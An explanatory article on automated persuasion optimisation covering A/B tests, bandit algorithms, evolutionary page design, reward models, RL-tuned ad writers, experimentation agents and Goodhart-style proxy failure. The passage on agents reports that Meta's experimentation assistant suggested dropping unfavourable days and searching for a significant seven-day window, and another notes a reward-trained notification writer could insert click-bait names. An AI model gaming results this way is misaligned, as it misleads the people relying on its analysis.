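# Machine-Learned Persuasion Optimisation: Searching for Persuasive Messages and Designs with Clicks and Other Behavioural Data

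## What persuasion optimisation is

Persuasion optimisation is the practice of improving a message by trial. A sender shows an audience several versions of an advert, headline, slogan or web page, counts how people react, and keeps the version with the best count. In the machine-learned form, software does some or all of this work. It may write the versions, choose who sees which, and use the results to write new ones. Advertisers, publishers, shops and political campaigns all use the practice. They usually count something quick and easy to collect, such as clicks, though their goal is usually something slower and harder to observe, such as a sale, a vote or a change of opinion. Much of the dispute about the practice concerns how well clicks can stand in for those goals.

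### A museum advert

In January 2012 three researchers in Trento, Italy, bought Google adverts for a cycle of medieval frescoes in a local tower. They were developing software that rewrites museum commentary in more or less emotive language, and they wanted a cheap way to find out whether stronger adjectives persuade better. Guerini, Strapparava and Stock (2012), in *Ecological Evaluation of Persuasive Messages Using Google AdWords*, describe two adverts that differed only in their adjectives. One had a "gentle knight" and an "African lion", the other a "valorous knight" and an "indomitable lion". Over 48 hours, for 30 euros, Google displayed the pair 38,082 times in four English-speaking countries. (The paper calls these 38,082 subjects, though one person may have seen an advert more than once.)

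The milder advert drew 31 clicks from 18,463 showings and the stronger one 20 clicks from 19,619. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this wide about 8% of the time, and the researchers reported no significant overall result. They then split the data by search term and found a difference that Google's software marked as significant, among people who had searched for "medieval art". The percentages for that group work out at five clicks against one. By chance, six clicks would split at least that unevenly, in one direction or the other, more than one time in five, and looking at several search terms made it more likely that at least one would show such a split. A second test, with the adjective moved to the advert's title, also found no overall difference, but did find a "significant" one in a subset of the data with about four clicks. There is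 therefore very little evidence for the paper's conclusion that mild wording beats strong wording in some circumstances.

The method is a loop. Someone produces *variants*, which are versions of one message that differ in some respect. A platform shows them to people, and software counts a reaction. The sender keeps the variant that scores better and, if there is money left, writes new variants of it and repeats the process. The Trento group completed the loop once. Part of their writing was already automated, since they took candidate adjectives from a table of the words that most often precede "knight" or "lion" on the web, then had three people rank them by emotional force. A more patient sender could repeat the loop a thousand times, basing each new set of adverts on the best performers from the previous set.

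An *A/B test* assigns people at random to different variants and compares a number between the groups. Random assignment makes the comparison trustworthy because the groups then differ only by chance in everything except the wording. To keep the assignment random, the researchers chose plain rotation over the "optimize" setting in AdWords, Google's advertising system. In the second test, Google nonetheless showed the stronger advert 524 times and the milder one 462 times, for reasons internal to its system. Bandit algorithms deliberately give up the even split by sending more traffic to the leading variant while the test is still running.

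### Engagement, action and changed minds

An *engagement metric* measures quick, observable reactions, such as clicks, opens, likes, shares, viewing time and *follows* (requests to see an account's future posts). The museum test used the most common one, *click-through rate* (CTR), which is clicks divided by showings. The CTR was 0.17% for the gentle knight and 0.10% for the valorous one. A *conversion* is the action the sender wants after the click, such as a purchase, a sign-up or a donation. The Trento adverts led to a website with a "Book a visit" link, and the researchers labelled a click on that link "complete success".

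Guerini and colleagues took CTR to show a message's first impact, time spent on the site to show interest or attitude, and conversions to show that the persuasion had worked. They warned that a message might have a lower CTR but a higher conversion rate. However, the results they published are click rates, which don't show whether the gentle knight brought more visitors to the tower or only more people to the web page. CTR served here as a *proxy*, an easily collected measure that stands in for the outcome that matters.

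A *persuasion effect* is the difference in belief, attitude or behaviour between people randomly shown a message and comparable people who did not see it. The museum test had no such comparison group, because everyone it counted saw one advert or the other. This hardly matters for clicks, since nobody can click on an advert that never appeared, but it matters a good deal for bookings. Some people who search for medieval art would have visited the tower anyway, and an advert that reaches them just before they book will look very effective without changing whether they visit. A message's *incremental effect* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without it. An A/B test between two adverts can only rank them, and does not measure the incremental effect of either.

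Engaging people, getting them to act and changing their minds can each happen without the others. A reader can click on a startling headline without changing any opinion, and a shopper can buy because a button was easier to find. The Trento researchers observed that people may also be convinced by a message and still not react, because they do not much care about the subject.

Commentators have long conflated these. In 2009 the developer Dustin Curtis varied the words of a link from his blog to his Twitter account. "I'm on twitter" got clicks from 4.70% of visitors and "Follow me on twitter" from 7.31%, according to Leary's *How Content Can Affect Conversions*, which called these conversion rates. Adding "You should" raised the figure to 10.09%, according to Kottke's *You should follow me on Twitter*. The best wording beat the first by 173% (Willison, 2009), though about seven visitors in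 eight still did not click. These percentages count only clicks on the link, and following the account took a further step on Twitter. Curtis nevertheless inferred, in a passage quoted in Kottke (2009), that people have less control over their actions than they might think. CBS News' *Significantly Increase Customer Response with Careful Word Choices* went further and promised businesses "an almost supernatural level of control over your customer".

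### From sign-up pages to generated adverts

Senders tested messages before the web existed, chiefly in direct mail, but websites made the tests fast and nearly free. The tests also gave junior staff a way to overrule their managers. In a set of teaching slides, Kohavi (2009) describes how Greg Linden at Amazon proposed recommending products to shoppers based on what was in their carts. The most senior person in the room thought this would distract people from paying and that the project should stop. A simple experiment showed that the feature was a great success.

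Barack Obama's presidential campaign made such testing famous. In December 2007 it tested the page that greeted visitors to its website and asked for their email addresses. According to Dan Siroker, the campaign's director of analytics, his team crossed four button labels with six images or videos to make 24 combinations, and showed one at random to each of 310,382 visitors, or roughly 13,000 per combination. The original page signed up 8.26% of its visitors. The best combination, a family photograph above a button reading "Learn More", signed up 11.6%, a difference far too large to be due to chance with groups of that size. Campaign staff had strongly favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every still image.

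Siroker (2010), in *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment*, calculated that the new page brought in an extra $60 million. He assumed that the improvement held for the rest of the campaign, credited the page with 2.88 million of the roughly 10 million eventual sign-ups, and multiplied that by $21, the average donation per address. (A later chapter by Siroker, *How A/B Testing Helped Win the White House—Twice*, puts the figure at $57 million.) The rise in sign-ups is solid, but the dollar figure is a guess about what those sign-ups were worth. Its main weakness is the use of the average, because people who sign up only because a button has a softer label are probably less committed than people who would have signed up regardless, and may give much less. The campaign also went on to run dozens more tests, so it would hardly have kept the old page for a year. Siroker had by then founded Optimizely,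 a company that sells testing software, and the post ends by recommending it.

Neither number measures whether the page won Obama any votes. In an interview for Xconomy's *Hunting HiPPOs*, Siroker recalled telling colleagues that he might not know how "to convince somebody to vote for" Obama but could show them what an experiment had found. Most visitors to a candidate's website already like the candidate. For the 2012 race, the campaign made a serious effort to address the separate problem of changing voters' minds, and its experimenters randomly assigned voters to receive different messages. The journalist Sasha Issenberg, in a passage quoted in *Poor Little Burckhardt* (2013), called changing minds "the most vexing problem in politics".

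Newsrooms use such tests to choose headlines. By October 2009, The Huffington Post was showing readers one of two headlines at random for the same story, and after five minutes everyone saw the one with more clicks, according to Nieman Lab's *How The Huffington Post uses real-time testing to write better headlines* (2009). The practice spread, and Upworthy ran thousands of these tests. For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (2019), Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed ten people who worked with headline testing or sold the tools for it. An editor would typically enter two to five headlines into the system, which showed them to different readers until one was reliably ahead, usually on click-through rate (CTR). Some systems then automatically showed the winner to every reader. Several interviewees had begun to test less because the same patterns kept winning and their writers had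 learned them. The interviewees said they wanted better headlines as well as more traffic, and that the two aims were mostly compatible. But CTR doesn't measure whether a story informed anyone or affected public life.

Until recently people had to write the variants, which limited how many could be tested. Software began to take over the writing in the 2010s. *Ads Built By Algorithm* (Claburn, 2015) reported a claim by the company Persado that its machine-written marketing copy got better response rates than copy written by humans. Large generative models then made the writing almost free. In 2023 Meta introduced tools that produce alternative texts and backgrounds for an advert, and said that marketers who tried them saved five hours or more a week (Fortune, 2023). The next year its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that advertisers would eventually supply only "a business objective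 and a budget" (quoted in AdExchanger).

Much of that now exists. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) reported that more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for making adverts, and PPC Land traced the growth from 4 million over roughly half a year. In June 2026 Meta began offering selected advertisers a system that it said would "learn what ads are performing, generate new [ads] based on what works" and test them, as quoted in Hutchinson's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (2026). The same month, Amazon announced a rival system that rewrites display adverts to suit the shopper and the device. Amazon Ads (2026) advertised click-through rates up to 37% higher and conversion rates 26% higher. Neither rate alone separates the purchases that an advert caused from those that shoppers would have made without it.

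Testing many variants takes a large audience, even when writing them is free. At the click rates in the Trento study, a sender would need to show each advert nearly 50,000 times for a good chance of confirming a difference as large as the one between the two knights. A hundred variants would need about five million showings. This is one reason to use a reward model, a program trained on past results to predict how a new text will score. The sender can then test many more variants with much less evidence from actual people, because most variants don't have to be shown to anyone.

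### Two questions

A system can fail in two quite different ways. Its metric may not track influence, or it may track influence when more influence is harmful.

If clicks rise but purchases and opinions don't change, the sender has paid only for attention, and the audience has put up with whatever headlines or buttons got the most clicks. Experiments can detect this failure of measurement if they include people who saw no message and track the outcome the sender cares about.

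A metric can track influence closely without showing whether that influence is good or harmful. A fraudster who buys adverts and counts payments from victims has a conversion figure that does this very well, and every improvement in it means more losses for victims. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged in 2026 that fraudulent adverts "might" have brought in 3–4% of the company's turnover, which The Media Leader put at between $5 billion and $7 billion. Fortune reported in April 2026 that Americans had lost $2.1 billion to social media scams in the previous year. A small museum could use the same methods to attract visitors who are glad they came. Distinguishing the museum from the fraud requires more than click rates or sales figures. Someone has to judge whether the message was true, what people lost by acting on it, and whether they would have agreed to be influenced in that way if they had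 understood what was going on.

How someone answers one of these questions also limits what they can consistently say about the others. Critics who think clicks are mostly noise have less reason to fear that a system built to maximise clicks will change the result of an election, though they may still object to the headlines it produces. A company that tells advertisers how many extra sales its system causes will find it hard to argue to a regulator that the adverts hardly influence anyone.

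## How automated systems search over messages and page designs

Every method of searching for a persuasive message repeats the loop that the Trento researchers went through once. The methods differ mostly in how much information they get from each showing. The simplest show every variant to an equal share of the audience until the test ends, while the most elaborate predict how a new text will score before anyone has seen it.

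### Fixed tests

In a fixed A/B test, the sender decides in advance what to count, how many people to include and how large a difference would be convincing. No one acts on the results until the test has included that many people.

Suppose three slogans, A, B and C, have each appeared 1,000 times and drawn 30, 36 and 25 clicks. B is ahead, but if A and B were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 45% of the time. The sender would have to show A and B about 14,000 times each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between click rates of 3.0% and 3.6% at the usual 5% significance threshold.

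Senders who get impatient and check results early raise the risk of a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, a test of two identical slogans gives a false alarm one time in twenty if the sender looks once, at the end. A sender who looks ten times and stops at the first "significant" result gets a false alarm nearly one time in five. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), who built an assistant for experimenters at Meta, therefore argue in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that launch decisions should rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment begins. This rule protects the result, but it also means that slogan C keeps its third of the audience until the end, however badly it does.

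### Moving the audience during the test

Bandit algorithms reduce that loss. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide their plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

Always choosing the option with the highest estimated success rate is a poor strategy. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the worst option is tried first and succeeds twice, its estimated rate rises above the 50% that the algorithm assumes for the untried options, and the algorithm may keep choosing it forever. Picking an option at random some fixed fraction of the time prevents this, but it keeps showing variants that are already almost certain to lose.

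Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, explores only where real doubt remains. Its simplest version uses a *Beta–Bernoulli model*. "Bernoulli" means that each showing either gets a click, with some unknown probability θ, or doesn't. "Beta" refers to the curve that describes what the algorithm has learned about θ so far. The curve Beta(α, β) has a height proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1) and an average of α/(α+β). A common starting point is the flat curve Beta(1, 1), which treats every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Each click then adds one to α, and each showing without a click adds one to β. The updated curve is called the *posterior*. After 30 clicks and 970 showings without one, slogan A has the posterior Beta(31, 971).

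When the next visitor arrives, the algorithm draws one random click rate from each slogan's curve and shows the slogan with the highest draw. It might draw 3.4% for A, 3.2% for B and 2.6% for C, and so show A even though B has the better record. Over many visitors, each slogan appears in proportion to the chance that it is the best of the three. For the numbers above, these chances are roughly as follows.

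| Slogan | Clicks in 1,000 showings | Posterior | Average click rate | Chance of being best | Share of the next 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Beta(31, 971) | 3.1% | 21% | 210 |
| B | 36 | Beta(37, 965) | 3.7% | 74% | 740 |
| C | 25 | Beta(26, 976) | 2.6% | 5% | 50 |

If the true click rates matched those observed, this split would bring in about 34 clicks from the next 1,000 showings, against 30 from an even split. If the clicks then arrive as expected, with 6 for A, 27 for B and 1 for C, the chance that B is best rises to about 80%, and B's share of the audience rises with it. The system needs no fixed stopping point, and a slogan that was unlucky early on can still recover.

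The drawback is that the sender learns little about the losers. The simple model also assumes that click rates stay constant. If people click more at weekends, and B gets most of its showings then, B will look better than it is. An evenly split test avoids this problem because every slogan gets the same mix of days.

### Pages with thousands of versions

Three slogans are easy to compare one by one. Pages are harder because the number of combinations multiplies with each added element. Obama's campaign had only 24 combinations to test, but a page with ten elements and four options for each has more than a million. Testing one element at a time is manageable, but it can miss good combinations. For example, a white button may do badly on a white background and well on a blue one, so a designer who tests the button on white first will discard it before trying it on blue.

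*An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes a bandit that Amazon built for this problem. It treats a layout's appeal as the sum of a baseline, a weight for each piece of content, and a weight for each pair of pieces that appear together. A standard curve converts the sum into a probability of purchase. The model stays small because it leaves out effects that depend on three or more pieces. The page with a million layouts would need only 761 weights, and each showing of a layout also gives information about all the others that share some of its parts.

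The bandit applies Thompson sampling to the weights. For each visitor it draws a random value for every weight from that weight's current curve, then looks for the layout with the highest total. Checking every layout would take too long on a large page, so it uses *hill climbing*:

1. Start from a random layout.
2. Pick one element at random, try all its options with the rest of the page held fixed, and keep the best.
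3. Repeat until no single change helps, then start again from another random layout and keep the best result overall.

The search runs inside the model in milliseconds, and the visitor sees only the final choice. In a simulation with 512 layouts, one hill climb scored about 42 of them and found the best layout 35% of the time. Five climbs would find it nearly 90% of the time.

Amazon tried the system on a message promoting one of its services. The message had a title, an image, a list of bullet points, an acceptance button and a link for declining. The image had three versions and each other element had two, making 48 possible layouts. For 12 days, Amazon divided visitors at random among three algorithms: the new bandit, one that ran a separate bandit for each element, and one that treated the 48 layouts as unrelated. The winning layout produced 21% more purchases than the median layout and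 44% more than the worst. Hill and colleagues estimated that an ordinary test of all 48 layouts would have needed 66 days to detect a difference of 5%.

These figures come from Amazon's own staff. The 21% compares the winner with the median of the layouts Amazon drew up for the test, not with a page already in use. The experiment also gave little support to the idea that motivated the system. Because the elements hardly affected one another on that page, the separate bandits settled on the same layout in three days instead of nine. On a mobile version with 32 layouts, the researchers found significant effects from pairs of elements. The clearest lesson is that sharing information between layouts saves a lot of time, since the algorithm that treated the layouts as unrelated had barely settled on anything by the end of the desktop test.

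A second approach borrows from biological evolution. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes Ascend, a commercial product of Sentient Technologies, where all ten authors worked. Ascend treats a page as a genome, a list with one entry per element. It starts with pages that each differ from the existing page in one entry, and shows each to around 2,000 visitors. Pages with higher conversion rates are more likely to become parents. A child page takes each element from one parent or the other (crossover), and the software occasionally changes an element at random (mutation). The better half of the old and new pages survives into the next round.

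One example is a search box on a website that directs people to online courses. The designers chose nine elements with two to nine options each, which made 381,024 possible designs. Over 60 days in late 2016, the automated system Ascend tested 111 of them on 599,008 visits. The existing design converted 5.61% of visitors, while the best evolved design converted 8.22%. The best design had a bright background, a white button with black text and a more active invitation to click.

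Picking the top scorer from many noisy results tends to favour lucky designs. With 2,000 visitors per page and a true conversion rate of 5%, the top-scoring of 37 equally good pages would appear about 20% better than it was. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, conceded that the design Ascend selected was most likely a lucky one and not the true best. They proposed using a bandit algorithm to divide the traffic within each generation, then holding a final contest among the best designs from all generations. In simulations, this picked winners more reliably.

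For the search box, Sentient had already run a separate A/B test of the top three designs. The best beat the original by 43.5%, so luck does not explain the result. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the test had only about 6,500 visits. If these were split evenly among the four pages, the data would be consistent with any gain between roughly 13% and 74%.

*Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) later reported that Ascend's improvements usually ranged from 10% to 200% across hundreds of web interfaces. It also shows an evolved sign-up box in neon colours that a human designer would be unlikely to choose. Because the search scores designs by conversions alone, ugliness counts against a design only if it drives visitors away.

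### Matching variants to people

The methods described so far look for a single variant that works best for everyone. A *contextual bandit* also uses what the sender knows about each visitor, such as location, device or past behaviour, to learn which variant works best for which kind of visitor.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed an influential version called LinUCB for choosing the featured story on Yahoo's front page. It describes each visitor and article by a list of numbers, x, and keeps a set of learned weights, θ, for each article. When a visitor arrives, it gives every article this score:

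θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted chance of a click, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A records the kinds of visitors who have already seen the article, so the bonus is large for a visitor unlike any of them. The constant α sets how much the algorithm explores. LinUCB shows the article with the highest score, observes whether the visitor clicks, and updates that article's weights. It does not observe how the same visitor would have reacted to the other articles.

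The LinUCB algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored who the visitor was, based on records of more than 33 million visits. The researchers calculated this from past traffic in which Yahoo had chosen stories at random, and did not test the algorithm on live visitors. The method applies directly to messages, with slogans in place of stories.

When Hill and colleagues added visitor information to their page model in simulations, it improved results only if visitors differed enough in what they responded to. Otherwise the extra weights slowed learning. Personalisation also makes the results harder to interpret. If the system mostly shows slogan A to students and slogan B to pensioners, the slogans' click rates no longer show which one is better.

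### Learning from old tests

A bandit's estimates apply only to the particular slogans or page elements it has tested, so it starts from scratch with each new set of variants. A large platform can train a reward model on its records of millions of past comparisons, and this model also works on new texts.

Raw click rates make poor training data. An advert may do well because of its picture, its product or the people who saw it. Comparing two texts from the same advert removes most of this. The standard approach, the *Bradley–Terry model*, assumes that each text has a hidden strength s, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

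P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A neural network gives each text a strength score, s. Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A text that scores one point higher than its rival has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Training makes the recorded winners as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)), where σ is the logistic function. Pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to this average, while those it ranks wrongly by a wide margin add a lot.

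Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a model at Meta on about 7 million pairs. Each pair came from an advertiser who had tried several texts with the same image and targeting. On pairs it had not seen, the model picked the text with more clicks 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The records are noisy, so even a model that always picked the text with the higher true click rate would often disagree with them. For example, if one text has a true click rate of 3.3% and another 3.0%, and each appears 2,000 times (the minimum for this dataset), the better text will get more clicks only about 70% of the time. The Meta tool that produced the records also searches for the text that engages people most, and it may have shown the two texts to different kinds of people. A difference in clicks could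 then partly reflect the audience rather than the text, a problem called *divergent delivery*.

The simplest way to use a reward model is to write many candidates and send the one with the best score. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, does this for the notifications that draw people back to its app. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes notifications for each video in several styles, including suspenseful, emotional and practical. A second model compares two notifications and estimates which would get more clicks. It learned this from small A/B tests of different notifications for the same video, and it is right about 74% of the time. In a live test, the system replaced 85% of the machine-written notifications Kuaishou was already sending, and the click rate on those rose by 14%. The number of people using the app each day rose by 0.067%.

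A more powerful method changes the writer itself. Reinforcement learning has the language model produce texts, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. The general objective is to maximise the average value of

s(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the brief, such as an advertiser's original text, and y is the new text that the model writes in response. The reward model gives the score s(x, y). The probability that the model in training would write y is π(y|x), and π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this training began. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the model has drifted, and its average is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model now writes a text ten times as often as it used to, the logarithm is about 2.3. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for drifting, so with β at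 0.1 that text loses 0.23 points.

In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(s/β), where s is the text's score, and then rescales the results to sum to one. When β is 0.5, one extra point of score makes a text about seven times as likely relative to other texts. When β is 0.1, the same point makes it about 22,000 times as likely, and the model writes almost nothing but the highest-scoring texts. A large β keeps the model close to its original style. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on the kind of text that people used to write, and its scores become less reliable as the writing moves away from that.

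Meta's researchers used this objective with an extra penalty for length, because the model tended to write longer and longer adverts. After enough training, the score kept rising but the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To choose which version to keep, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and some human ratings. Meta then tested the resulting model, AdLlama, with advertisers on Facebook.

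Bie and colleagues experimented with the same kind of training at Kuaishou but did not deploy it. They judged that a model trained to raise the score could learn to add names of pop idols and specific numbers, which attract clicks, whether or not they matched the video. In a newer Kuaishou system, one model both chooses the video for each user and writes the notification. According to *PushDualGen* (2026), the model is trained further every day on new click records. In a 14-day test covering about 150 million users, the system raised clicks by only 0.43%, but people properly watched 69.9% of the videos they opened, compared with 64.5% otherwise, and marked fewer with a dislike. The test cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of better video choices.

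### Agents that plan the next experiment

In all these systems, people still decide which elements may vary, which styles to write in, and which metric to use. Since early 2026, companies have described agents built on large language models that take over part of this work. The best documented of these agents tune recommendation systems, which select the videos or products people see, rather than write messages.

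Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, published in August, describe one that works on Kuaishou's shopping recommendations. It begins with a library of past experiments, sorted by setting and goal. Given a new goal, the agent retrieves relevant cases and writes a strategy with specific settings. Human reviewers can block a risky strategy but do not edit it. After a live test, the agent records the outcome in a tree whose branches are successive modifications, and gives each version a utility score:

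U = Σ wⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −Δₖ)

The first sum adds up the changes in the metrics that the company wants to raise, each multiplied by a weight for its importance. The second covers "guardrail" metrics, such as viewing time, that the company doesn't want to harm. A guardrail counts only if it falls, and λ sets how much the fall counts. The agent also shrinks each change according to its uncertainty. The agent then either adjusts the settings of a promising version or, if progress has stalled, goes back to the library for a different idea.

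In one trial the agent went through five rounds in eight days, and its last version raised the value of sales by 4.8% over the existing system. Human experts had taken 14 days and ten rounds to reach 2.7%. The agent's speed is impressive, but the evidence that it found a better strategy is weak. Given the margins of error, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if the two strategies were equally good. The last version was also the best of five, so luck may have inflated its measured gain, and its effect on the number of orders was not clearly different from zero.

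YouTube has gone further in letting automated agents choose what to optimise. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that share a journal of past experiments. One proposes changes and checks them against old data, and the other chooses which to try on live users and when to stop. Together they run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten when engineers worked by hand. Their changes can include rewriting the reward, the formula that defines a good recommendation. One rewritten formula, which gave weight to signs that a user was actively engaged, raised the main metric for one part of the site by 0.17%. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results.

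These designs could also be used for things other than recommendations, and the advertising system that Meta introduced in June 2026 is supposed to run a similar loop over adverts.

In everyday use, such agents do more modest work. Daley and colleagues at Meta had hoped that their assistant would make decisions and invent things to test, but in 45% of requests users only ask it to fetch or analyse results. It was also too compliant. In several sessions it suggested dropping the days on which a favoured variant had done badly, which reliably produces false successes. One experimenter asked it to find any seven-day period in which the result was significant. An analyst would need hours for that search and might object, whereas the agent can do it in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for such requests.

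## Why optimising a proxy can fail: the theory

These systems usually optimise messages for the number of clicks, because sales, votes and changes of opinion are too rare or too slow to guide a search.

### Why senders settle for clicks

A simple rule gives the number of showings that each variant needs in an A/B test:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

Here p is the rate of the reaction, such as the click rate, and δ is the difference the sender wants to detect. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) derive the 16 in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. Each showing either gets a click or doesn't, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the measured difference between two variants has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For an 80% chance of detecting δ at the usual 5% threshold, δ must be 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

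A sender therefore needs about 124,000 showings of each variant to tell a click rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%. Suppose 2% of clicks lead to a purchase. The purchase rates are then 0.062% and 0.066%, and detecting the same relative gain takes about 6.4 million showings of each variant, roughly fifty times as many, because purchases are fifty times rarer than clicks.

Even very large sites face this limit. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of popular web page features, such as rounded buttons, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. They could not measure effects on purchase rates or revenue in a practical length of time, so they counted actions such as clicks and adding items to carts instead.

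Some outcomes also take too long to observe during an experiment. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The experts said a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, whereas platforms judge their business by the quarter or the year. The problem is worse for a political campaign, which gets its votes only once, after its last advert has run.

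### What selecting on a proxy buys

Suppose every variant has a score on the proxy, M, and a true influence on the outcome, G, both in standard deviations above or below the average variant. Suppose also that the two are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that G changes on average in a straight line with M. If their correlation is ρ, then

G = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where E is random variation unrelated to the score. A sender who picks the highest score out of n variants gets an unusually high M but only an average E, which is zero. The expected influence of the winner is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve.

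| Variants tested | Expected top score | Expected influence, ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 | −0.65 |

When the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, testing a thousand variants on it instead of ten roughly doubles the average gain. The result is about the same as the average gain from testing ten variants on the outcome itself (1.62 against 1.54). Individual winners vary a lot. When a sender tests ten variants on this proxy, the winner has less influence than the average variant about one time in five.

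If the correlation between score and influence is zero, the sender might as well pick at random. If it is negative, testing more variants makes the result worse, because a larger set contains higher scores and higher scores go with lower influence. A sender with a thousand free machine-written slogans would then do worse than one who could afford only ten.

Better measurement does not solve this. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, split the correlation into two parts:

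ρ = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between a change's true effect on the proxy and its true effect on the outcome. "Noise" is the variance that chance adds to the measured proxy, and "signal" is the variance of the true effects on it. More traffic reduces the noise and brings ρ closer to r, but never past it. If r is negative, a more accurate test leads to the choice of a worse variant.

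### Where the bell curve misleads

The selection formula assumes that one correlation describes every variant, including the extreme ones that only a large search finds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined what happens when this assumption fails. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the goal and error are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected goal keeps rising as the sender selects more strictly. If the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, however, stricter selection raises the expected goal at first but eventually brings it back down to the level of a random pick. A power law produces enormous values far more often than a bell curve does, so an extremely high score almost always comes from an enormous error.

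*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the error to depend on the goal. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, the expected goal still rises with the score, provided that the goal varies more than the error. This condition rules out a negative correlation ρ between the score and the goal. In the paper's example with power-law errors, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and selecting strictly for high scores drives the goal towards its minimum.

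A few bad variants can be enough to make optimisation fail. Suppose that one slogan in 200 is clickbait, with a click score six standard deviations above average and an influence two below. The others follow the formula with a correlation of 0.5. Across all slogans, clicks and influence still have a correlation of 0.4, which looks reassuring. But the expected gain in influence from picking the highest-scoring slogan peaks with a set of 15 to 20, returns to about zero with a hundred, and is close to −2 standard deviations with a thousand, because a set that large almost certainly includes clickbait, which then gets the highest score.

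El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar collapse in a simulation of a recommender system whose user gradually comes to like whatever it shows. Their proxy underestimated how fast the user's tastes would shift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting with the best proxy score produced a true satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling because they built it to be simple.

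### The winner's curse

Even a sender who wants only clicks will overestimate how many the winner will get, because the top scorer in a test has usually been lucky. This happened with the page designs that Ascend selected. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

For example, suppose that ten slogans have true click rates averaging 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and that each gets 10,000 showings. Chance adds an error of about 0.17 points to each measured rate. On average, the winner's measured rate will be 3.30%, but its true rate will be only 3.08%. It is still a better choice than a random slogan, but its apparent advantage over the average slogan is about four times the real one.

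The usual correction is to shrink the measured advantage according to how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences, which here means multiplying it by 0.26. Kessler explains in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* that adding up the measured gains of every feature launched at Amazon can greatly overstate what a team achieved. Shrinkage removes this bias if the company's assumptions about the spread of true effects are correct.

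The exaggeration is worst when tests are small and people share only the successes. Kohavi and colleagues (2022) discuss a published test in which a new landing page appeared to raise the conversion rate by 337%. The old page had converted 3 of 82 visitors and the new one 12 of 75. Detecting a 10% improvement would have taken about 41,600 visitors per page. The three researchers had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft, and had never seen a rise close to that size.

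Small tests also produce a higher proportion of false alarms among their "significant" improvements. If one idea in ten works, 22% of these improvements are false when tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and 53% are false when that chance is 20%.

The eight large experiments published in 2026 fit this pattern. All the effects were substantially smaller than earlier reports had claimed. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one in the opposite direction. Kohavi and colleagues accept that some features may work better under other conditions, but think it more likely that many of the original tests were too small.

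### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

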